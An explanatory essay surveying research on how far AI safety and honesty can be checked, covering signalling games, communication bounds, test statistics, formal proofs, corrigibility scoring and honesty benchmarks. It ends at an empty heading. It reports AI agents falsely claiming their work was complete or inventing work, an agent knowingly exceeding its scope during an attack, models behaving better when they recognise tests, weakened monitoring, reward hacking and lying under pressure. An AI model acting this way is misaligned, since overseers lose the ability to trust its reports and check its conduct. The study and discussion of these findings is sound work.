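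People who rely on an AI's own account of its work are in a similar position. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a test of ten models in the coding tool Claude Code. Of the 849 failed runs, 641 still ended with a message that the work was complete.

Many tasks also lack a clear end. Keeping a dam safe is ongoing work, and while a research project does finish, someone has to judge when it is good enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their self-review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, yet both agents stopped with hours left and less than half the money spent.

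Finally, if a wrong move were irreversible, the person couldn't learn by trial and error. Only 2 of the 24 codebooks get both east and north right, and each of the others leads to at least one wrong move. Someone who picked a codebook at random would have a 1 in 12 chance of reaching the target.

### Success without shared meaning

Those two codebooks agree that P means east and Q means north, but one correctly has R as west and S as south, while the other swaps them. On a trip to the north-east, a person using either codebook never makes a wrong move, so the AI never has to send R or S. If all 24 codebooks were equally likely at the start, a successful trip rules out 22 and leaves the person with an even chance of having the right one, however many more trips they make to the north-east.

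The mistake matters when the person has to walk home, 3 squares west and 4 south. But going south instead of west still brings them closer for the first four moves, so the display doesn't show the mistake until the fifth.

Juba and Sudan showed that this kind of misunderstanding is possible with their example of two speakers whose dictionaries swap left and right. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial agents can easily develop it on their own. In the paper's game, a sender sees one of two states (a red or a green light, say) and sends a signal to a receiver in another room, who opens or closes a switch. Each colour calls for a different action, but nobody tells the agents which. The sender can't see the switch and the receiver can't see the light, so they share only the signal and the reward. Each agent plays both roles at different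 times.

The researchers ran the game 1,000 times with two agents. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs were earning the best possible reward. The researchers then measured how often the sender, if given its own signal, would have taken the same action as the receiver. In about 40% of runs it would have done so almost every time, and in another 40% almost never.

For example, suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Agent A sends "zig" for red, and B opens the switch when it receives "zig". When B is the sender, it sends "zig" for green, and A closes the switch. Both get the full reward every time, although they use the word in opposite ways.

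These arrangements failed when the researchers added a third agent that could play with both of the others. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was only 0.80 out of 1. Pairs that had shared meanings from the start adapted and coordinated successfully again. Most of the failed runs were ones in which the pair had misunderstood each other, and many of these ended up near chance.

Three agents who all played with one another from the start almost entirely avoided the problem. They earned 0.99, the sender's intent was met 98% of the time, and a fourth agent could join without lasting damage. This is because agent B has to respond correctly to "zig" from both A and C, so A and C must use it for the same colour, and the same argument applies to every other pair. When the researchers kept two of the three agents apart, the reward again reached 0.99, but the sender's intent was met only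 half the time. When those two later played together, the reward fell to 0.71.

The 40% figure probably doesn't carry over to people working with AI. The main game had only two states and two actions, no people took part, and the agents had far less in common than a person and an AI usually do. But larger and less symmetrical versions of the game led to the same conclusions. The experiment also gives someone who works well with one AI reason to be wary when a new model replaces it, or when they have to pass its signals on to a colleague.

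### The cost of agreeing about many goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, uses mathematics to study what happens when there is more than one goal. In this model, a person called Alice and a robot called Rob have $M$ objectives. Each objective is a function $f_j$ that gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. Alice and Rob start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and they exchange messages until, for every objective,

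$$\Pr\big[\,\lvert E_{\text{Alice}}(f_j) - E_{\text{Rob}}(f_j)\rvert \le \varepsilon\,\big] > 1 - \delta$$

Here $E$ is each party's expectation after everything it has heard. In other words, the parties probably agree, to within a small margin, on how well each objective is being met.

With $N$ agents and at most $D$ states for each objective, Nayebi proved that the number of messages they need is at most on the order of

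$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

The lower bounds matter more for the sceptics. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of this work and a later paper, explains that in the worst case the minimum amount of communication grows in proportion to the number of objectives and the square of the number of agents. Going from one objective and two agents to ten objectives and five agents therefore multiplies this minimum by about 60. No protocol can avoid this, even if the agents cooperate fully and have unlimited computing power. The minimum grows more slowly with the number of agents if the AIs only have to agree with people and not with one another, so Nayebi regards the number of values as the more fundamental obstacle.

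Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the minimum also grows in proportion to $D$. If the agents have limited computing power and learn about the world by sampling it, the resources they need can grow exponentially with $D$ when rare events matter. In one example, the amount exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what people wanted, is inevitable when the number of states is large.

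For a task with one objective and two agents, the upper bound shrinks to the order of

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. On a grid where the target is at most ten squares away in each direction, $D$ is 441 and makes little difference. But a world described by just 40 yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion states, so $D$ dominates. Agreeing about a single objective, such as curing one patient, can therefore still take a very large number of messages. If Alice and Rob had started from the same beliefs, they would need only about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages (1,000 here), however many states there were. But people have little reason to expect an unfamiliar AI to share their starting beliefs to that extent.

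Nayebi's assumptions mostly make agreement easier. The agents are perfectly rational, they want to agree, and each knows how the other's initial knowledge divides up the possible states. Each can therefore work out exactly what a message rules out, so no message is opaque. Nayebi treats this as a best case and argues that if agreement is hard here, it will be at least as hard in practice.

However, the lower bounds describe the worst case over all possible objectives, and real objectives may have a structure that makes them much easier to agree about. Agreement is also different from checking, since Alice and Rob can agree and both be wrong. And a person on the grid can check a move without agreeing with the AI about every possible state, because the display shows whether the last move helped. Nayebi's results support the sceptics' claim that having one goal is a great advantage, but they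 don't show that people can't check progress towards several goals.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Sceptics can also point to AI's own record. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where people can easily verify success and its performance on open-ended tasks. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Developers can easily use it for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but not for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

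All three are among the researchers who gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers, and they cite that study as evidence. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But when the original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions, they gave them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. The study covered only two papers, the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and developers have since released stronger models.

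METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a similar divide in November. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of METR's report on the tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the point that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

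These results show a gap, but a single set of tests can't show that the gap is growing. Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. In one benchmark, experts and models both score more than a thousand conceptual arguments. Models have improved steadily on it for three years and would match the experts in early 2028 if the trend continued. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

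AI's record is mixed even on tasks with measurable results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement. But progress sped up around the start of 2026 on a benchmark Todd cites, which scores how efficiently models design AI experiments. Both tests give numerical scores, so ease of checking can't fully explain where AI does well.

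Todd has probably shown that open-ended tasks won't stay out of AI's reach for long. But this doesn't answer the sceptics, who question whether people can tell when an AI has done such a task well. Every trend Todd cites relies on something people can score or count, so it can't cover goals that nobody has learned to measure. If AI also becomes very good at achieving those goals, people will have more reason to follow its advice but still no better way to notice when the advice is bad.

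### Features that people can restore

A better reply to the sceptics is that many open-ended goals have parts that people can check. Todd similarly calls verifiability a matter of degree. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried checking such parts in scientific research. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and the conditions that any good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions.

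Necessary conditions like these work better for rejecting papers than for accepting them, because a paper that meets every condition might still be trivial or wrong in a way the scientists didn't anticipate. The conditions partly restore a clear goal for the agents, but the scientists still have to judge whether a paper that meets them is any good.

Welleck also ran an integrity check, which 114 of the 135 papers failed. The most common failures were claims of work that the agent had never done and numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. This comes close to restoring a check that the advisor can't influence, because it compares the paper with a record of what the agent did, but it works only while the agent can't edit that record.

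Testing for shared meaning can take little effort. A person who has narrowed the possible codebooks to two can find out which is right by practising with a target one square to the west before they have to find their way home. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest a "misunderstanding detection" team of three agents who have all played successfully with one another in every situation. Any newcomer who coordinates with one of them can then be assumed to share their meanings. Covering every situation is easy with two colours of light but very hard in a medical ward.

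People can also make many mistakes reversible by trying advice on a copy of the software or in a small pilot, though a pilot can't reproduce everything that happens at full scale. To get more frequent readings, Nayebi recommends checking safety over short periods and repeating the check. Heproved that no procedure can verify, for every possible AI, that it will stay safe indefinitely, but that checking any fixed, finite period is computationally feasible. These checks would still miss harm that builds up too slowly to show in any one period.

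An agreed goal is harder to restore. Nayebi suggests choosing a few objectives for each setting, and is optimistic that this will work for agents such as coding agents, which have to write good code rather than settle moral questions. But people often agree on a short list by leaving out whatever they disagree about. If they agree to judge the new road only by journey times, the goal no longer includes the farm, and the display will look perfect even if the farm is bulldozed.

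More instruments can show some of what is missing. If a second display warned the person in time about nine hazards in ten, the chance of at least one harm in 100 trips would fall from 63% to about 10%. But someone has to know what the second display should measure, which is easy for contaminated ground and much harder for a side effect that no doctor has yet connected with the drug.

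## How much of safety can be checked

A person who reaches the target on the grid can prove it with one reading of the display. Safety claims usually can't be proved this way, because they concern something that must never happen. One step onto contaminated ground refutes the claim that a walker will never step there, but a thousand clean steps don't prove it while the walker still has further to go.

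*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an AI agent that took part in July's attack on Hugging Face. The agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". That one incident was enough to refute any claim that such agents never knowingly exceed their instructions, whereas no number of earlier runs without an attack could have proved it.

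In a closed setting, people can sometimes prove that an AI will never do something by checking every case. The grid has only 35 shortest routes to the target, so someone could inspect them all for contaminated squares. No one could list every case for an AI that answers questions from the public.

Someone who can read and understand a program may still be unable to check that it is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who can program can understand it. But the program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it means proving the conjecture. Searches up to 4 × 10^18 have found no counterexample, but they don't prove that none exists.

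### What tests can show

Tests can't prove that a failure will never happen, but they can limit how often it happens. Suppose an AI fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. The chance that $n$ independent trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

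Statisticians call this the rule of three. If testers see no failures in 10,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A popular AI system could quickly reach 100 million uses, and this bound would still allow about 30,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses, testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

The bound is very weak when there are few trials. After one success, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the same point about demonstrations of AI agents, which can show that a task is feasible but reveal little about rare failures.

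The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 100 requests may be little better than 100 trials, for which the bound is 3%. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so an attacker may be able to trigger a failure every time even if ordinary users would meet it only once in a billion uses.

Models that recognise tests weaken the bound further. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability $r$ and always behaves well when it does, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only the unrecognised trials then provide any evidence, and the bound on its failure rate in real use becomes

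$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the model recognises 90% of tests, 10,000 trials count as 1,000, and the upper bound is 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no bound. Testers can't just run more trials to make up for this, because they don't know $r$.

Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. In a 2026 experiment that Großmann cites, Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about evaluations can make a model look safer than it is. The researchers supplied this knowledge deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models behave this way. But descriptions of evaluations are public, and ordinary training data probably contains some. Kale and colleagues, also in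 2026, found that monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being watched.

Both findings fit Anthropic's translations of Claude Opus 4.6's internal states, which suggested that the model often suspected a test without mentioning it. The translations make it hard to assume that $r$ is zero, but they don't give its value either, since a model can suspect a test without behaving better as a result.

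### When two tests are enough

People can manage with far fewer tests if they know enough about what they are testing. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted a kind of "driver's test" for robots. They assumed that a person's values take the form of a reward function $R$, which gives every state of the world a score. A robot with policy $\pi'$ is aligned, to within a margin $\epsilon$, if

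$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest expected total score that any policy could achieve from state $s$, and $V_R^{\pi'}(s)$ is the expected total score of the robot's own policy from that state. Brown and colleagues found that a person who can design the test environments needs to observe the robot's policy in only two of them to verify its alignment across an infinite family of environments.

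A simplified example shows how so few tests can cover so many situations. Suppose a delivery robot cares only about time and the flower beds it crushes, and its owner thinks saving a flower bed is worth a ten-minute delay. In one test, the robot can save a bed by taking a nine-minute detour, and it should take it. In the other, the detour takes eleven minutes, and the robot should drive over the bed. If the robot passes both tests, it values a bed at between nine and eleven minutes. If it always acts on that value, the owner can predict what it will do on streets it has never seen.

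The prediction assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features that the person knows and shares. If the robot also cares about some other feature, such as being near a charging point, neither test would show it. If the robot knows it is being tested and cares about what happens afterwards, it may pass in order to be released.

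Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be arbitrarily complex, so a weighted sum of them is less restrictive than it sounds. But somebody still has to know what the features are, and nobody has a list of them for a language model. There is also no good evidence that language models consistently maximise any fixed reward. The result is best read as showing how much the number of tests depends on what people already know about the system.

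### What proofs can show

A proof can cover every case, including the ones an attacker would choose. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the expected result of these tests into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size.

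EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that each of 239 small test programs built from the libraries, once compiled, exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover a noticeable fraction. The work took a few weeks.

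The guarantee applies to a model of a computer in which a single-threaded program runs on a RISC-V chip with fixed memory and Linux behaves as specified. It covers only particular entry points to each library. In some cases Claude had to patch bugs before the proof would work, so those proofs apply to the patched code.

A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. A banking app that pays the wrong person and exits normally still satisfies the property. Programmers call such mistakes logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they break the implicit rules for how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has none, someone would first have to write those rules down.

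Other projects have narrowed the difference between the modelled computer and a real one. The x86 chips in most PCs and servers are harder to model than RISC-V, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof that covers the whole run of an x86 program on Linux. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in the properties they proved. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), they verified security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages.

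The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read because Lean's kernel checks them. But people still have to trust the specifications and the description of how the chip behaves, which take up about 26,000 lines. That is 520 pages to check at 50 lines a page, and a mistake in them could make the proofs irrelevant.

AI can write these trusted parts too, but it is much less reliable at this than at proving. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to formalise the deliberately false step that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The AI made $x$ a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and any conclusion follows from a condition that can't be met, so the false step became provable.

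In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. AI-written models of real software were almost always valid in form, but scored only about 46% on whether they matched the code they were supposed to describe. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing this problem, but the examples are convincing.

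All of these proofs concern ordinary software. A large AI model is much harder to verify, partly because nobody can write a full specification of what it should do. Großmann cites a proof that, for one idealised kind of transformer, checking even simple properties can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For now, proofs are more useful for the software around a model, such as the sandbox it runs in or the mechanism that shuts it down.

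### Splitting safety into parts

People might not need a specification of everything an AI should do if they can specify a few parts of safety and measure each one. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries this for corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it and shut it down. The AI gets a score on five measures:

- **Deference:** +1 if it waits for a person's approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself off.
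- **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
- **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact:** a penalty for changing the expected value of other things on a list, such as the power supply.
- **Usefulness:** how well it does the task.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five measures, with the largest weight on deference and the smallest on usefulness. Suppose the weights are 20, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and usefulness ranges from −1 to 1. An AI that acts without approval loses 40 points on deference. It could gain at most 26 on the other four measures combined, so it always does better by waiting for approval.

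Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, an AI that maximises this sum over a single round always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact low. No single ordinary reward can guarantee corrigibility in every setting, because an AI may score more by resisting shutdown or tampering with the reward.

The theorem allows for errors in learning the measures, but its guarantee is much weaker for longer tasks. Its conditions can hold only if the AI gives each round less than a ninth of the weight it gave the round before. For any given level of error, the upper bound on the probability of failure then grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it soon exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

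Splitting safety into parts still makes some of it easier to check. People can test an off switch by pressing it and search a log for unapproved actions. Low impact is harder to check, because the penalty covers only the things on the list. Nayebi suggests ways to estimate all five measures in current language models, but acknowledges that the available signals for honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens and not yet for agents that run for hours. These estimates are proxies, and an AI trained on them may learn to score well on them without becoming safer.

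Doing well on the safety measures also doesn't make an AI beneficial. Nayebi proves that an AI can be perfectly corrigible and still do more harm than good, or do good without being corrigible. The proof that this design benefits people assumes that the person switches the AI off whenever their evidence suggests that its plan is worse than stopping. If they can't understand the plan, their evidence may be a poor guide to whether it is worse.

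### Why no rulebook can clear every safe program

Pérez-Acle proves that no general method can certify every safe system, even for a rule as simple as "never open the safe". The proof considers a gatekeeper who can read a program's code, has unlimited time and must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can always decide this correctly. If such a program $D$ existed, someone could write a program $G$ that runs $D$ on $G$'s own code and then does the opposite of what $D$ predicts. $G$ would run forever if $D$ predicted that it would stop, and would stop if $D$ predicted that it would run forever, so $D$ would be wrong about $G$.

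For any program $M$, we can build a new program that runs $M$ privately and opens the safe if $M$ stops. The new program is safe exactly when $M$ never stops. Suppose a rulebook provided a checkable certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one. To find out whether $M$ stops, someone could run $M$ while searching for the new program's certificate. Eventually either $M$ would stop or the search would find a certificate, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such rulebook can exist.

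Some other requirements are even harder to check:

| Requirement | Can evidence always reveal a violation? | Can evidence always confirm compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these within a fixed time limit | Yes | Yes, at the cost of running the program for about that long |

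In the second row, two reports that match so far may differ later, and if one is shorter than the other, the program may just be slow. In the third row, a request that has no answer yet might still get one later.

Rice's theorem is a more general result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to alignment, which is a property of a system's behaviour. The paper also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself.

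Real computers are finite, so in principle someone could check every state they can reach, but a program with only 100 bits of memory can have about 10^30 states. Pérez-Acle shows that there is no reliable shortcut, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is always right must therefore take almost the whole time limit on some programs, which saves little time over running them in a sandbox.

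Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify that an AI will stay safe if it is truly general and can keep changing itself. The theorems support a weaker conclusion, that no single method works for every system. An engineer only has to verify the system they have built. Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary software, yet Claude proved properties of 239 programs. An AI could also accept only changes to itself that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as giving up some generality, which may be worthwhile.

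How often the problem arises depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. Programs written to defeat the checker fooled every checker that didn't run them for the full time limit. An AI's code is unlikely to resemble random instructions, so these rates don't apply to it. The experiment still suggests that the impossibility results matter most when the program's author is trying to get past the check.

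### Rejecting some safe programs

A gatekeeper can avoid the impossibility results by giving up on a verdict for every program. Pérez-Acle writes the aim as

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

where $P$ is the set of safe programs, $O$ is the set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit and $A$ is the set it does admit. The gatekeeper never lets in an unsafe program, but may turn away safe ones that nobody needs. Linux already does this for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the core of the operating system. It admits only the ones it can prove safe.

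Cruder rules reject more safe programs. One simple rule admits a program only if it doesn't contain the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle found that this rule admitted 72% of the safe programs in tiny simulated systems with three states, but only 47% in those with five. More careful methods classified 98% of all programs with up to four instructions as safe or unsafe, and made no mistakes. Nobody knows what that figure would be for the much longer programs that AI agents write.

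People can also limit what they promise, as in Nayebi's proposal to check safety over fixed periods. The method wouldn't require a developer to reveal the model's weights. But it counts a system as safe only if the probability of a violation within the period is exactly zero. By the rule of three, a limited number of sampled runs can't distinguish zero from one in a billion, so an audit based on sampling could only show that violations are rare.

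Refusing when unsure works only if doing nothing is safe. A program that does nothing will never open the safe, but it won't answer any requests either. If an AI controls a hospital ventilator, refusing to act could kill the patient. Pérez-Acle compares duties to act to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. These duties are harder to certify than prohibitions, as the third row of the table shows.

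A monitor can instead block a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, so nobody has to predict it. This works well when the operation is easy to recognise, like opening a safe or deleting a file, but harm usually isn't easy to recognise. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian of attacks that manipulate the context in which an AI agent reads its instructions. Filters for catching these attacks did little better than chance, and the researchers argue that any fixed policy will either let some through or block legitimate requests.

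Sometimes people can reword a requirement so that evidence can confirm it was met. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring something that the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A company might replace "the AI never deletes a file that someone needs" with "the AI records a person's approval before its first deletion". A single log entry can prove that the AI met the second requirement. But the entry doesn't show that the person who approved the deletion knew what was in the file.

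## How much of honesty can be checked

Someone who approves the deletion of a file usually relies on what the AI has told them about it. They need statements that are truthful (they match the world), honest (they match what the AI believes) and not misleading (they don't leave the listener with a false belief). A statement can meet one of these requirements and fail another:

| What the AI says about the file | The facts | True? | Honest? | Misleading? |
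|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody has opened it since May" | The AI read this in a faulty log, and someone opened the file yesterday | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The finance team no longer needs it" | The AI believes the team still needs it, but the team stopped using it last week | Yes | No | No |
| "Nobody has opened it this month" | The AI knows that the payroll program opens it on the last day of every month | Yes | Yes | Yes |

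Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define truthfulness and honesty, and a third property that links them, as rules about every statement $S$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Truthful:}&\quad \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\\
\text{Honest:}&\quad \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)\\
\text{Undeluded:}&\quad \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)
\end{aligned}$$

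An AI that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. An AI that says nothing is perfectly truthful and honest too, so a useful test has to also measure how much the AI tells people.

People can check an AI's truthfulness by comparing its statements with the facts, but to check its honesty they also have to know what it believes. A developer could evade an honesty rule by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. A system with many parts can also mislead people without any one part being dishonest, as when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that colleagues know to be false. Evans and colleagues also worry about "strategic delusion". If training rewards an AI both for stating a falsehood and for saying only what it believes, the AI can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

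They therefore recommend starting with truthfulness and penalising "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the AI could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard works well for claims about train times and case law, but it helps much less when nobody but the AI can judge how likely a statement is to be true, which is often when people most want its advice.

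### Right answers and guesses

The simplest measurement is accuracy on questions with known answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that also measures whether a model recognises the gaps in its knowledge. The test's net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right can therefore expect to gain

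$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

points by answering, which is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 50%. A test that counted only right answers would reward every guess.

The company Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, also publishes a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

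This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It varies widely among leading models. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, have a rate of 4%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

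OpenAI's models had recently improved. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for the first Astra. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so the later rate of 59% doesn't show that Astra got worse.

Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance seem to be separate skills. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it answers about 12% of questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. The rate also doesn't show how many wrong answers a user will get. A model that knew only 20 answers in 100 and had a rate of 15% would give 12 wrong answers, as many as Fable.

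A wrong answer isn't necessarily dishonest. The test can't distinguish a reckless guess from a sincere mistake, and it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. It also matters who does the testing. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed some of its own figures for Astra after launch. Evans and colleagues point out that an AI that talks to people one at a time could lie only to those who know least about a subject, while experts who tested it would find it accurate.

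### Calibration

An AI doesn't have to choose between guessing and declining if it says how sure it is. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements to which it gives 80% confidence are true. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$ (1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

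Lower scores are better. Suppose three AIs each answer the same ten questions and get the same eight right:

| Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 | 0.16 |
| 99% for every answer | (8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²) / 10 | 0.196 |
| 95% for the right answers, 20% for the wrong ones | (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.2²) / 10 | 0.01 |

The first AI is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the two wrong answers. The third AI is far more useful, even though its high confidence levels are slightly too low and its low ones slightly too high.

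The Brier score also rewards an AI for reporting what it thinks. If it believes a statement has probability $q$ and reports $p$, the score it expects is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$, so exaggerating and playing safe both cost it something.

A good record still doesn't rule out lies. Suppose an honest AI gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 statements, and 900 turn out to be true. It looks perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. Another AI could get the same result by making 900 statements it knows are true and 100 self-serving ones it knows are false, and giving 90% confidence to each.

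### Consistency and pressure

When nobody knows the right answer, people can still check whether an AI agrees with itself. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that a bridge will need repairs within five years and, when someone rephrases the question, a 50% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100% but come to 120%, so at least one must be wrong by ten percentage points or more. A person can see this without knowing anything about bridges.

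If an AI's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can still be false. An AI that has learned the superstition that a broken mirror brings seven years' bad luck may repeat it however someone words the question, and an AI that always tells the same lie will be just as consistent.

Another check compares what a model says with and without a reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used it in *The MASK Benchmark* to separate lying from error. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. For example, a model is counted as lying if it says in a neutral conversation that a toy failed its safety test, but says the toy passed when acting as the manufacturer's press officer. If it wrongly says in both settings that the toy passed, that is a mistake and doesn't lower its honesty score. According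 to Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, the pressure can be direct or indirect.

Ren and colleagues found in March 2025 that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The result is too old to show much about how honest the models of late 2026 are, but it is a good reason not to treat rising accuracy as evidence of rising honesty.

MASK assumes that the neutral answer reveals the model's belief, so a model that lies in both settings passes. A post introducing *The MASK Benchmark* adds that the benchmark counts evasion as not lying, even when a model misleads the user by leaving something out. An AI that wants to deceive people has little need to make false statements, because it can steer them with true ones, as the debate research showed.

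### Agents with a secret to keep

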